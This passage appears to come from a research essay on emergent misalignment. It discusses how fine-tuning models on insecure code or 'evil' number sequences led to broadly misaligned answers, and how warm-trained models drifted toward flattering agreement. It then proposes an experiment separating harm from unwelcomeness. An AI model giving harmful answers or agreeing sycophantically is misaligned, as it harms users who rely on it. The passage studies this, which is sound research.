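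On the other reading, the model picks up a related but coarser concept that is easier to learn than the one training targets. This concept would be a proxy for badness, such as "things a villain would say" or "answers people wouldn't want".

The strongest evidence for the hopeful reading is that training on insecure code stopped causing misaligned answers when the user had asked for such code, which is a fairly subtle moral distinction. The best evidence that the model picks up a coarser neighbouring concept is the similarity between the directions for bad taste and bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers after training GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The sequences included many numbers such as 666, which is harmless in itself but associated with evil in human writing, and 911. The warm models fit this coarser reading as well,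 because they went from being kind to people toward agreeing with them.

The second reading looks more likely for the models tested so far, though the two are partly compatible. "Answers people wouldn't want" could be a natural joint in human conversation without being the distinction a developer cares about when she tries to train a model not to harm people.

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying harm and unpleasantness independently. One group of models would learn from answers that are harmful but welcome, such as friendly reassurance to frightened patients that they can skip a treatment they need. Another group would learn from answers that are harmless but unwelcome, such as tactless remarks and expressions of odd tastes. Both groups should get the same questions, with answers matched in format and length. A third group, the control, would learn from answers that are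 both harmless and welcome. The researchers would then test all the models for harmful behaviour on subjects far from the training topics, and score each kind of harm separately.

| Training answers | If harm is a joint for the model | If training moves a concept like "unwelcome answers" |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful but welcome** | Other kinds of harm increase. | The model becomes more agreeable, and unrelated harms hardly change. |
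| **Harmless but unwelcome** | Other kinds of harm hardly change. | Other kinds of harm increase. |

If both groups became more harmful, the model would probably have a single concept for every kind of bad answer, of which harm is only one part. The existing results on unpopular tastes already point to the right-hand column in the second row. The first row matters more, and the warm models don't provide a result for it because their training replies were supposed to be accurate. One of the tests should involve a confused patient who is happy to sign a consent form, because a model that had learned only to avoid unwelcome answers would let her sign.
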